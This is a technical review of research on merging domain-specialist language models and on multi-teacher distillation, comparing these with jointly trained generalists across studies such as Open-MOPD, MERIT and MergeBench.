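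Giving every teacher equal weight reduced the agentic tasks' share of the loss, and their score rose by three points. Long agentic answers still outweighed short ones in that version, so the improvement seems to come from reducing the domain's total weight. Plain MOPD, which also averages over all tokens but lacks the other parts of the method, did even worse on agentic tasks, scoring 69.26 compared with the starting checkpoint's 72.90. A large share of the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a domain will improve, and too large a share may do harm.

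### Rebalancing supervision in Open-MOPD

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026), an open study of a smaller model, found a more extreme imbalance. The team fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on mixed data, then used reinforcement learning to train specialists in mathematics, code and instruction-following from it. When they distilled each specialist into a separate student, the three students together recovered 88% of the specialists' gain. Plain MOPD into a single student recovered 36%, about the same as an equal-weight merge (33%) and half as much as task arithmetic (72%). Most of the single student's loss therefore came from combining the domains, not from distillation itself.

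Instruction-following was the most underrepresented domain, supplying 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged 409 tokens against about 10,500 for mathematics and code. Correcting this through sampling would require about 34 times as many instruction prompts and leave little room for the other domains. Gao and colleagues instead multiplied each domain's loss by its target share divided by its actual share, which made an instruction token count about 48 times as much as a mathematics or code token.

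Domains with equal shares of the training tokens came to contribute unequally to training. Gao and colleagues estimated each domain's share of the training signal by multiplying its token share by the average size of the teacher's feedback per token. That feedback shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, and it shrank fastest for instruction-following. Within 25 updates, instruction-following's share of the signal fell from 49% to about 9%, although its token share was fixed at a third. Gao and colleagues then gave more weight to domains where the feedback was still large. When they instead favored domains whose feedback had shrunk, the weight on instruction-following more than tripled, and training collapsed at update 74.

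A third change dealt with outdated feedback. Developers often save time by making several updates from one large set of generated answers, but the student changes after the first update. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated the student's probabilities before each update and reused the stored teacher probabilities. This added no measurable running time.

| Configuration | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Gain recovery |
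|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 0% |
| *One update per set of answers* | | | | |
| Plain MOPD | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 36% |
| Equal token shares | 20.55 | 19.57 | 47.53 | 53% |
| Equal shares, adjusted for remaining feedback | 21.00 | 19.31 | 49.50 | 64% |
| *Four updates per larger set of answers* | | | | |
| Plain MOPD | 21.62 | 19.72 | 46.49 | 54% |
| Equal shares, adjusted for remaining feedback | 23.05 | 21.07 | 47.16 | 71% |
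| The same, with recalculated feedback | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 83% |
| Specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 100% |

Gao and colleagues' main result is the rise from 36% to 83%. About 18 points of that rise came from switching to larger sets of answers, without any rebalancing. With the larger sets, the two rebalancing steps added 17 points and recalculating the feedback added 12.

Equal token shares alone raised the instruction score by almost four points, which is good evidence that this domain had received too little training. Then adjusting the shares for remaining feedback gave code more than half of the token weight on average and cut the instruction share to 17% late in training, yet the instruction score rose by two more points and the code score did not improve. As in Liang and colleagues' study, once a domain has a reasonable share, giving it more weight doesn't reliably improve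 skill.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the teachers disagree with one another. All three teachers scored the same student text, and their highest and lowest probabilities differed by more than a factor of about 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. Removing the tokens with the most disagreement lowered the average score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Disagreement on the same text is therefore an unlikely cause, but interference is still possible, because training on each teacher's separate prompts can push the shared parameters in opposite directions even if the teachers agree on all the text they both score.

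### The first-order comparison

An uneven division of training can make a generalist weak in some domains, but this doesn't show that a merge would do better. The simplest calculation favours the generalist. Suppose the gradients g₁ to g_K stay constant during training and the optimiser is plain gradient descent. Each of K specialists trains for T updates, and the generalist trains for KT updates on an even mixture, in which every domain supplies 1/K of the loss. The results are

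specialist i = θ₀ − ηT gᵢ

equal-weight merge = θ₀ − (ηT/K) Σ gᵢ

generalist = θ₀ − ηT Σ gᵢ

The merge and the generalist move in the same direction, but the merge goes only 1/K as far. With four specialists, it changes the loss in every domain by a quarter as much as the generalist does. Both approaches use the same amount of data, because each specialist sees T full batches from its domain, while the generalist sees 1/K of a batch from each domain in each of its KT updates. If the generalist trained for only T updates, it would see 1/K of the specialised data and end at the same weights as the merge. At first order, then, fewer updates on specialised data can make a generalist worse than the merge only if it sees less than 1/K of that data.

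*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) proves that when each update uses the whole dataset, a task vector from one pass is the negative gradient times the learning rate. Adding the task vectors therefore reproduces one step of joint training, while averaging them divides that step by K. Over further passes, the sum diverges from joint training by an amount that depends on the square of the learning rate and, according to *Model Merging* (2026), on the curvature of the loss.

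### What could give merging an advantage

If a merge beats a generalist trained on the same data, the reason must be something that the first-order calculation leaves out.

Curvature alone doesn't help the merge much, though it is one candidate because gradients shrink near a minimum, where the generalist gains little from moving farther. Suppose there are four domains that don't affect one another, and each specialist update covers 10% of the remaining distance to the minimum. After ten updates, a specialist achieves 88% of the possible loss reduction. The generalist reaches 87% after forty updates, and the merge reaches only 30%. If all the losses are smooth and convex and training continues until the average loss stops falling, the generalist reaches the lowest possible average loss, so no merge can beat it on that measure. A merge could still win in particular domains, on benchmarks that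 the training loss tracks poorly, or against a generalist that stopped training too early.

Conflict between domains makes the merged model differ from the generalist only when the loss has curvature, meaning that gradients change as the weights do. With constant gradients, opposing changes cancel just as completely in the merge as in the generalist. When gradients change, each specialist follows its own path while the generalist follows a compromise, so the merged model and the generalist can end up with different weights. This may favour either approach, since specialists whose weights move too far apart no longer merge well.

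The optimiser could make a larger difference. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained with a variant of Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. A constant gradient therefore produces a step of about the same length whatever its size. Suppose mathematics training pushes a parameter up with strength 1 and code training pushes it down with strength 4. The two specialists move it equally far in opposite directions, so their average leaves it in place. A generalist moves it down at every update, which harms mathematics. Merging can therefore protect domains with small gradients, such as those in Wu and colleagues' experiment, from domains with large ones. But Adam also increases how far the generalist moves relative to the merge. If only one of four domains affects a parameter, the generalist moves it 16 times as far as the merge does, compared with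 four times under plain gradient descent.

Random variation between batches also adds noise to the parameters, and averaging independent specialists cancels some of it. In the first-order calculation, though, averaging reduces the useful change by the same factor as the noise. This helps merging only if the remaining noise is harmful in itself, as it may be when the learning rate stays constant to the end of training. Hauzenberger and colleagues kept their learning rate constant after a warm-up, so this could have contributed to their result.

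Finally, a merge stays closer to the starting checkpoint, which helps if longer training damages skills the model already had. Limiting this drift clearly mattered in Liang and colleagues' experiments. They started the student from a merge and used a frozen copy of that merge as an extra teacher, to hold the student near its starting point. Without the extra teacher, gain recovery fell from 91.3% to 60.8%. A developer can test this explanation with little compute by scaling the generalist's changes down to 1/K of their size and evaluating the result. If the scaled-down generalist matches the merge, the benefit came from the shorter distance and not from training specialists separately.

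### Which domains joint distillation overwrites

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, extend the comparison to second order. The KL divergence between the student and specialist i is at its minimum when their parameters are equal, so its slope there is zero and only the curvature is left. For specialists in the same basin, the quantity that MOPD minimises is approximately

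½ Σ pᵢ (θ − θᵢ)ᵀFᵢ(θ − θᵢ)

Here pᵢ is domain i's weight in the loss. The Fisher information matrix Fᵢ measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the specialist's output probabilities on its own domain. The minimum is a weighted average of the specialists, known as the Fisher merge:

θ = (Σ pᵢFᵢ)⁻¹ Σ pᵢFᵢθᵢ

Suppose mathematics training moved one parameter from 0 to 1, code training left it at 0, and the mathematics outputs are nine times as sensitive to it as the code outputs. With equal weights in the loss, MOPD settles at 0.9, while a plain average gives 0.5. Joint distillation can therefore keep more of both specialists than linear merging when they depend on different parameters. If the loss is an average over tokens, however, the weight pᵢ is the domain's share of the tokens. A domain with 1% of the tokens then has little influence except on parameters to which its outputs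 are very sensitive.

The full Fisher matrix, like the Hessian, is too large to compute, so Liu and colleagues searched only among weighted sums of the task vectors. Using unlabelled prompts, they picked the coefficients that minimised the largest estimated error in any domain. For Gao and colleagues' specialists, the coefficients were 0.60 for mathematics, 0.62 for code and 0.80 for instruction-following. These sum to about 2, so the result is a form of task arithmetic, not a linear merge. The merged model averaged 32.5, against 28.2 for the plain average and 30.9 for a distilled student that Gao and colleagues had released. Liu and colleagues re-ran all the tests, and their scores are not directly comparable with those in Gao and colleagues' study.

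They then measured, on a squared scale, how much of each specialist's change in output probabilities the merge failed to reproduce. It missed 12.8% for mathematics, 5.2% for code and 1.5% for instruction-following. They predicted that further joint distillation would mainly damage code and instruction-following. Where the merge already matches a specialist closely, that domain has little left to gain, but updates for the other domains still change the parameters it depends on.

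| Domain | Left unreproduced by the merge | Merge | After 50 updates of joint distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.8% | 23.9 | 22.9 |
| Code | 5.2% | 24.1 | 21.8 |
| Instruction-following | 1.5% | 49.6 | 46.8 |
| Average | | 32.5 | 30.5 |

Code and instruction-following did lose the most, and four other versions of joint distillation also left the average score below the merge's. The code score fell by almost three points in 20 updates even with a penalty that held the average KL divergence between the student's outputs and the merge's to about 0.0014 per token. It also fell when the student's outputs stayed very close to the code teacher's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interference happens in the shared parameters, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the teachers rarely disagree about individual tokens.

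Three domains are too few to establish that the unreproduced share predicts which skills suffer. After ten updates, code had already lost 3.3 points and instruction-following 1.8, the opposite order from what their shares would suggest. A specialist with a small share can also still improve the merge. When Liu and colleagues trained a separate copy of the merge on each domain, even instruction-following improved by 0.5 to 1.6 points in its own copy.

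They got their best model by adding one eighth of the mathematics copy's changes to the merge, which raised the average to 33.0. Mathematics improved by only 0.07 points. The theory doesn't explain why nearly all of the gain came from code and instruction-following, the two domains the method was meant to leave unchanged.

Joint distillation from a merge can also help considerably. In Liang and colleagues' study, it raised gain recovery from 24% to 91%, or to 61% without the extra teacher that limited drift. Their specialists had moved much further from the starting checkpoint, so the merge had left more to recover. The second-order approximation is also less reliable at such distances.

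## Merged specialists against one model trained on the mixed data

Hauzenberger and colleagues found that merged specialists beat a generalist trained on the same number of tokens, by a wide margin for one model family and a modest one for another. They attribute this to the generalist making fewer updates on specialised data, but that explanation fits their training figures poorly. Choi and Kim found a smaller advantage for merging and added controls that help identify its cause.

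### The xLSTM students

Hauzenberger and colleagues used merging as one step in a procedure for reducing the time and memory that language models need. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so long texts take a lot of both. Their student models keep most of the teacher's weights but replace this mechanism in every layer with two more efficient ones. One is attention restricted to a window of recent tokens plus the first four tokens of the text. The other is a fixed-size recurrent memory, taken from the xLSTM architecture, which compresses all the tokens processed so far. A learned gate mixes the two. When generating 131,000 tokens, a student needs about half the teacher's time and memory.

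The replacement damages the model, so training has to restore the teacher's abilities as well as build up a domain. All the specialists need much the same repairs, so their task vectors should overlap, and merging keeps the changes they share. Merging may therefore work better here than it would with specialists of an undamaged model. The generalist also had an advantage, because it had 20 billion tokens of training to repair the damage, while each specialist had only about 5 billion. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* reports that earlier conversions of this kind needed more than 10 billion.

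The teachers were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each one, Hauzenberger and colleagues trained four specialists and merged them linearly with these merge weights:

| Family | Mathematics | Code | Science | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Qwen | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The generalist had the same architecture and optimiser settings.

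### Where the merge won

The table groups the tests by whether the prompt included worked examples. The paper gives conflicting settings for two of them.

| Test | Llama merge | Llama generalist | Qwen merge | Qwen generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Worked examples in the prompt* | | | | |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
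| MBPP+ (MBPP with stricter checks) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| *No worked examples* | | | | |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| MATH (the full set) | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| CruxEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
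| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| GPQA (a larger set) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| *Conflicting settings* | | | | |
| MATH, hardest problems | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| CruxEval-I (predicting a program's input) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| *Graded out of 10 by GPT-5.1* | | | | |
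| MT-Bench (open-ended chat) | 6.05 | 5.45 | 5.96 | 5.55 |

Without MT-Bench, the merged model averages 0.48 against the generalist's 0.41 for Llama, and 0.58 against 0.54 for Qwen. The paper's averages are much higher, at 0.88 against 0.77 for Llama and 0.96 against 0.90 for Qwen, because they include MT-Bench on its ten-point scale, which makes that one test nearly half of each total.

MATH500, MATH, HumanEval, HumanEval+ and IFEval account for 85% of the Llama gap. These five tests draw on only three sets of problems, since MATH500 is a sample of MATH and HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval problems.

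The generalist's weakness appears almost entirely on tests without worked examples. On the eight such tests in the table, it trails by an average of about 12 percentage points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen. On the three tests that clearly had examples, the Llama generalist was one point behind, level, and five points ahead, and the Qwen generalist was one point behind each time. Examples show a model what an answer should look like, so part of the gap may come from how the generalist presents its answers rather than from weaker mathematics or programming. The tests differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint. Rerunning MATH with examples in the prompt would be an easy way to check this.

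The GPQA results are weak evidence about scientific knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 0.25. The Qwen merge roughly matches that score on GPQA-Diamond, and the other three students fall below it, probably because they often don't end with an answer the scoring program can read. The difference between 0.26 and 0.19 is about 14 of the test's 198 questions.

The paper's results probably mix up the rows for the Llama and Qwen generalists. As printed, the Llama generalist beats the merged model 72.8 to 68.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That score is almost four points above its own teacher's, and the average printed for each generalist matches the other's individual scores. If the rows were exchanged, the Llama generalist would score 66.6 and the Qwen generalist 72.8, and the merged model would win MMLU in both families, by 1.4 points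 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. The Llama generalist's only clear win would then be on MBPP+.

### Merges compared with their own specialists

Hauzenberger and colleagues also compared each merge with the specialists that went into it. The merges largely preserved the mathematics and code scores. The biggest losses were in science, where both merges scored below the science specialist on GPQA and GPQA-Diamond. They take this as a sign of interference between domains, but the merge weights are a simpler explanation. The science specialists had weights of only 0.20 and 0.15, at which the quadratic formula predicts that they keep 36% and 28% of their loss reduction, even without interference from other specialists.

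For Llama, however, the merge did substantially better than the chat specialist on IFEval, which tests instruction-following. The chat specialist's changes made up only a tenth of the average, so most of the merge's score of 0.69 can't have come from that specialist's training. The teacher scores 0.78 on the same test, so the merge's score more likely came from ability that the students inherited from the teacher and that averaging helped to preserve.

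### Counting the generalist's updates

Hauzenberger and colleagues report no experiment that tests their explanation, but readers can check it against their training settings. Every batch held 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens (262,144 tokens in total), and each domain made up exactly 25% of the generalist's mixture.

| | Generalist | One specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | about 76,000 | about 19,000 |
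| Tokens from the domain in an average update | 65,536 | 262,144 |
| Total tokens from the domain | 5 billion | 5 billion |

The generalist trained on the same amount of data from each domain as that domain's specialist, but spread it over four times as many updates, so "fewer updates" is wrong if taken literally. The totals could differ only if the 25% shares count documents rather than tokens. In that case, the generalist trained on more than 5 billion tokens from domains with long documents and fewer from the others.

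The explanation can still hold in a narrower form, in which concentrated training may work better. One update on pure mathematics would then achieve more than four updates on data that is one-quarter mathematics. To first order the two have the same effect, so any difference would have to come from curvature, the optimiser or noise.

The IFEval results are evidence against even the narrower version. The gap between the Llama merge and the generalist is largest on this test, at 20 points. If concentrated training were the reason, the chat specialist should have done best, since it had the most concentrated instruction data of any Llama model, but it did clearly worse than the merge.

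### Other differences between the merge and the generalist

The Qwen comparison is the cleaner of the two. Each Qwen specialist's mixture, scaled down to a quarter, reproduces the generalist's data for that domain almost exactly. The Llama generalist used this same mixture, but the Llama specialists did not:

| Domain | Llama specialist | Generalist's data for the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% from the largest source, 25% from a recent post-training set | 76% and 4% |
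| Code | 64% from the largest source | 60%, with similar shares for the other sources |
| Science | entirely from post-training sets | 91% from a specialised pre-training set |
| Chat | 90% from the largest source | 88%, plus 4% from a set made for instruction-following |

The Llama mathematics specialist was therefore trained on about 1.25 billion tokens from the recent post-training set, six times as many as the generalist. The difference in data could explain some of the 17-point gap on MATH500, but it is a poor explanation for the merge's 13-point lead on HumanEval, because the code mixtures were similar.

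The list of data mixtures also has second entries, labelled "FT", for the Llama science and chat specialists, but not for the generalist. These look like an extra stage of fine-tuning on newer post-training data. If that stage came on top of the 5 billion tokens, the training budgets were unequal. If it was included in them, the two specialists still finished on selected data, unlike the generalist.

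Hauzenberger and colleagues also tuned the merge weights. They tried several settings on small sets of downstream tests and lowered the weight of specialists that did badly across domains. They kept the generalist's mixing proportions at 25% each. The tuning favours the merge because the tests were similar to the final ones, although setting only four weights leaves limited room for overfitting.

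The constant learning rate also differed between the families. Llama's was 0.00001 and Qwen's was 0.0000007, about 14 times lower. A higher rate should produce more drift and noise, which averaging reduces, so it could explain the larger gap for Llama. The mismatched data could also explain the gap, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The paper compares one merge with one generalist in each family and reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. A 17-point gap on 500 problems is far too large to be sampling noise in the test. But much of the Qwen result consists of gaps of two or three points, which could come from random variation between training runs.

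Several additional runs would help to isolate the cause:

- **Single-domain batches.** Train the generalist on batches that each contain one domain, in random order. It would then make about 19,000 pure updates per domain, exactly as the specialists do. If concentration within a batch is what matters, the gap should shrink.
- **An average of generalists.** Train four models on 5 billion mixed tokens each and average them. If this average matches the merge, specialisation isn't the cause.
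- **A learning rate that falls to zero.** If the generalist catches up, its problem was noise or drift late in training.
- **Matched data and tuning.** Give the Llama generalist the specialists' actual mixtures, including any extra stage, and use equal merge weights or tune the mixing proportions as well.

Scaling down the generalist's changes, as described earlier, would test whether distance from the starting checkpoint is enough to explain the result.

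### MERIT: splitting data by conflict

Choi and Kim came closer to isolating the cause by changing how they divided the data. Their method, MERIT (short for "merge-ready instruction tuning"), is for training on large collections of instruction datasets. It has five steps:

1. At the starting checkpoint, compute the average gradient of each dataset from up to 200 examples.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between every pair of gradients. A negative value means that a small update which helps one dataset harms the other.
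3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the main axes of variation in a set of data, to find the axes along which the datasets disagree most.
4. Split the datasets in half along each axis in turn, keeping the numbers of examples balanced. One axis gives two groups, two axes give four and three axes give eight.
5. Train a separate copy of the starting checkpoint on each group, then average the copies, with each merge weight equal to the group's share of the training tokens.

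The copies, or branches, are unusual specialists because each has more to do with a kind of answer than with a subject such as mathematics. In the main experiment, the data came from 136 tasks involving images, and the gradients clustered by type of instruction, according to Choi and Kim's project page. Answering questions, classifying images and writing captions fell into different regions. The experiment compared the merged model only with joint training, meaning one model trained on everything, and didn't measure how much of each branch's own skill survived.

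Gradients estimated from 200 examples are rough but usable. For 100 of the tasks, their average cosine similarity with gradients computed from 1,000 examples was 0.85. The calculation took about two hours for the three-billion-parameter model. Training the eight branches and merging them then took 5 hours 24 minutes, compared with 4 hours 22 minutes for joint training. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the difference was 21 minutes in about 43 hours.

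### What the theory behind MERIT compares

Choi and Kim justify the method with the same quadratic approximation used for linear merging. Let L be the loss on the whole data mixture, λₖ the merge weight of branch k and τₖ its task vector. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the main directions of curvature, with curvatures h₁, h₂ and so on. Then

Σ λₖ L(θₖ) − L(θ_merged) = ½ Σⱼ hⱼ Var(uⱼᵀτₖ)

Var is the variance across branches, weighted by the merge weights. The right-hand side can't be negative, so the merged model's loss is never higher than the branches' average loss. Choi and Kim call the difference the merging gain. It is largest when the branches differ along steeply curved directions, and they argue that splitting by gradient conflict makes the branches differ in this way.

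However, a larger merging gain can come from worse branches rather than a better merged model, because the gain is measured from the average branch. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 4 and 1, and starts at (0, 0). Four datasets have their best values at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each branch takes one step with a learning rate of 0.1. Splitting the datasets by the first parameter moves the two branches to (0.4, 0) and (−0.4, 0), for a gain of 0.32. Splitting them by the second moves the branches to (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), for a gain of 0.005. Both pairs average to (0, 0), so the merged model is the same.

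The same thing happens whenever the groups are equal in size and each branch's movement is proportional to its average gradient, which is the approximation Choi and Kim use to compare splits. The theory therefore doesn't predict that a conflict-based split merges better than a random one, and it doesn't compare the merge with joint training. Zhu (2026) does make that comparison in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, proving that the final merge of models trained with limited communication can match the convergence rate of synchronised training, but not that it can exceed it.

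### How MERIT compared with joint training

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Two of the eight benchmarks largely determine the results, so the table shows them separately. LLaVA-Wild grades open-ended answers about images, and TextVQA tests reading text in images.

| Method | All eight | LLaVA-Wild | TextVQA | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
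| Starting checkpoint | 53.7 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 52.5 |
| Joint training, one pass over the data | 54.3 | 41.9 | 68.0 | 54.1 |
| Joint training, two passes | 54.7 | 42.8 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average of two joint runs | 55.4 | 45.0 | 68.9 | 54.8 |
| Random split, 8 groups | 54.5 | 42.2 | 73.7 | 53.4 |
| MERIT, 2 groups | 55.2 | 43.1 | 72.4 | 54.3 |
| MERIT, 4 groups | 55.7 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 54.0 |
| MERIT, 8 groups | 57.0 | 52.0 | 75.2 | 54.8 |
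| MERIT, 8 groups, gradients not normalised | 54.9 | 40.0 | 75.4 | 54.0 |

With eight groups, MERIT beat one pass of joint training by 2.7 points and won in all five pairs of runs. About four fifths of that lead comes from LLaVA-Wild and TextVQA. On the other six benchmarks, MERIT leads by 0.7 points and does worse than two passes of joint training.

On LLaVA-Wild, MERIT did not improve on the starting checkpoint, which scored 53.2. MERIT scored 52.0, while joint training lowered the score to 41.9. Choi and Kim attribute the drop under joint training to answers that became too short. When asked about the significance of a scene in a film, the jointly trained model gave a one-word answer, "love". Most of the training tasks call for short answers, so the lower score reflects a change in style as much as a loss of ability.

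On TextVQA, MERIT scored 14 points above the starting checkpoint and 7.2 points above joint training. A random split into eight groups achieved 5.7 of those 7.2 points, so splitting and averaging mattered more on this benchmark than sorting the datasets by conflict.

The overall advantage of conflict-based splits over random ones depends heavily on normalising each dataset's gradient to the same length before finding the main axes, as MERIT does. Without that step, MERIT's score with eight groups fell from 57.0 to 54.9, close to the random split's 54.5, and LLaVA-Wild accounted for nearly three quarters of the drop. In Choi and Kim's theory, the versions with and without normalisation are nearly equivalent when gradients have similar lengths, and with two or four groups they scored within 0.2 points of each other. The best result may therefore reflect a grouping that happened to suit LLaVA-Wild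 more than a general benefit of separating conflicting datasets.

Averaging two ordinary joint runs, which requires twice the training, scored 55.4, slightly better than MERIT with two groups. Averaging can therefore help without any specialisation. Hauzenberger and colleagues' experiment had no such control.

### Fitting the training data less closely

Choi and Kim also measured how far the models moved and how well they fitted the training mixture, using MERIT with four groups:

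| Passes over the data | Distance moved, joint | Distance moved, merge | Training loss, joint | Training loss, merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 0.71 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 19.7 | 7.5 | 0.56 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 10.1 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 34.6 | 11.9 | 0.06 | 1.33 |

The jointly trained model fitted the data far better than the merge at every stage, but the merge scored higher on the benchmarks after one pass. Learning too little from the data is therefore unlikely to explain the joint model's lower scores. The results are consistent with the merge learning less but also losing less of the starting checkpoint's abilities, as the Llama merge seems to have done on IFEval.

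Stopping joint training early did not produce the same benefit. After half a pass, the joint model averaged 52.7, below the starting checkpoint, and its LLaVA-Wild score had already dropped to 40.2. But by then it had moved almost twice as far from that checkpoint as the merge did after a full pass, so this result doesn't rule out distance as the cause.

Choi and Kim matched the total training data but did not control the number of updates. They tried several batch sizes for joint training and reported the best result, while the branches used one fixed size. This makes the joint baseline stronger, but it also prevents the experiment from isolating the effect of update counts.

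### Larger models and text-only data

The advantage shrank when Choi and Kim trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 1.6 million examples from 176 sources. Over three pairs of runs, MERIT with four groups averaged 55.5 and joint training averaged 55.2. MERIT scored higher in every pair, by between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

They repeated the comparison once from a stronger starting checkpoint, and MERIT won by 61.5 to 60.9. Almost everything in that result depends on LLaVA-Wild:

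| Model | LLaVA-Wild | MathVista (mathematics with images) | MMMU (university-level questions) | Average without LLaVA-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 67.1 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 57.8 |
| Joint training | 50.2 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 62.4 |
| MERIT | 66.2 | 43.0 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

Without that benchmark, joint training leads by 1.6 points. In mathematics, joint training raised the starting checkpoint's score by 10.3 points, while merging raised it by only 3.6. The jointly trained model is the better choice for a developer who mainly wants new reasoning skill from this data, while the merge is better for protecting open-ended conversation.

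Simple averaging worked better on these branches than more elaborate merging methods. On the first seven-billion-parameter model, TIES scored 50.4 and three newer methods scored between 41.0 and 46.1, all well below joint training. Choi and Kim suggest that these methods discard changes found in only one branch. They ran each method with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

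The text-only experiment is the closest to ordinary language-model training. Choi and Kim trained Qwen2.5-3B on 66 tasks from FLAN, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, and tested it on eight benchmarks. One pass of joint training averaged 57.6 and two passes averaged 58.3. MERIT with four groups reached 58.4, and a random split into four groups reached 58.3, so sorting the datasets by conflict made almost no difference here. Splitting and averaging gained about as much as a second pass of joint training while processing half as much training data. These branches were still groups of instruction tasks, so the result doesn't show how merging compares with joint training when each branch is a full specialist in mathematics or code. *MergeBench*, by He and colleagues, covers that case with a multi-task baseline.

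## Experiments on what makes specialists lose skill when merged

A merged model can score as well as the domain specialists it combines, or worse than the checkpoint they all started from. This depends mainly on that checkpoint, the number of specialists, how long they trained and how much their domains overlap. Elaborate merging methods beat a plain average under some of these conditions and do worse under others.

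### Merging compared with multi-task training

He et al. started from the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. From each of these eight checkpoints, they trained specialists in mathematics, coding, instruction-following, multilingual understanding and safety, and then merged all five. Generalists trained on all five tasks usually outperformed the merged models in those domains. He et al. say this holds especially when the tasks don't conflict and the developer can balance the data, but they used only one set of tasks, so they didn't measure how conflict or balance changes the result.

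The merges kept more of the starting checkpoint's performance on tests such as reading comprehension and translation. Choi and Kim found a similar trade-off with their seven-billion-parameter model. Training five specialists takes about as much compute as training one generalist, so merging saved little here.

Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off for Basque in *Merge and Conquer*. They continued the pre-training of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, then averaged its weights with those of Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. They compared this merge with an earlier model that had learned Basque and instruction-following in a single training run.

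| Test | Instruction-tuned Llama | Merge with Basque specialist | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque, multiple choice | 49.3 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| Translation into Basque (BLEU score) | 7.2 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Following instructions in Basque | 40.2 | 40.0 | 46.8 |
| Galician, multiple choice | 60.1 | 61.4 | 58.1 |
| Spanish, multiple choice | 68.2 | 67.9 | 64.6 |

Joint training did better than the merge on every Basque test, but the merge did better in the neighbouring languages. The merge has a practical advantage for small language communities, because they can reuse the same Basque specialist when a better instruction-tuned version of its base model comes out.

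### Starting checkpoint and model size

The starting checkpoint made a large difference in He and colleagues' results. The table gives score retention averaged over the five domains. Localize-and-Stitch finds the parameters that matter most to each specialist and merges only those.

| Starting checkpoint | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | Localize-and-Stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pre-trained only* | | | | |
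| Gemma 2 2B | 66% | 70% | 62% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 73% | 63% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 85% | 81% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| *Instruction-tuned* | | | | |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94% | 94% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 105% | 101% | 100% |

With plain averaging, score retention averaged 73% for the pre-trained checkpoints and 93% for the instruction-tuned ones. He et al. suggest that specialists with a longer shared history stay closer together and so merge better. Another possible explanation is that an instruction-tuned model already has some of these skills, which raises score retention. Measuring gain recovery would separate the two explanations.

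The effect of model size is less certain. The larger pre-trained models retained clearly more than the smaller ones, which He and colleagues attribute to small models having too little capacity for several tasks at once. But among the instruction-tuned Llama models, plain averaging retained less at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion. The 8B and 9B models were also trained differently from the smaller ones, with a learning rate five times higher and an extra stage of reinforcement learning for their mathematics specialists.

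These differences may explain why the larger pre-trained models lost more of their original skill. On tests unrelated to the five domains, plain averages of the 2B and 3B pre-trained models kept 99% and 97% of the starting score, while those of the 8B and 9B models kept 77% and 80%. A higher learning rate probably moved the larger specialists further from the starting checkpoint.

### When elaborate methods beat a plain average

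The choice of merging method mattered most when the starting checkpoint was weak. For pre-trained models, Localize-and-Stitch retained about 10 percentage points more than plain averaging, compared with 3 points for instruction-tuned models. One likely reason is that Localize-and-Stitch averages changes only where the selected parameters overlap, so a change selected for only one specialist keeps its full size.

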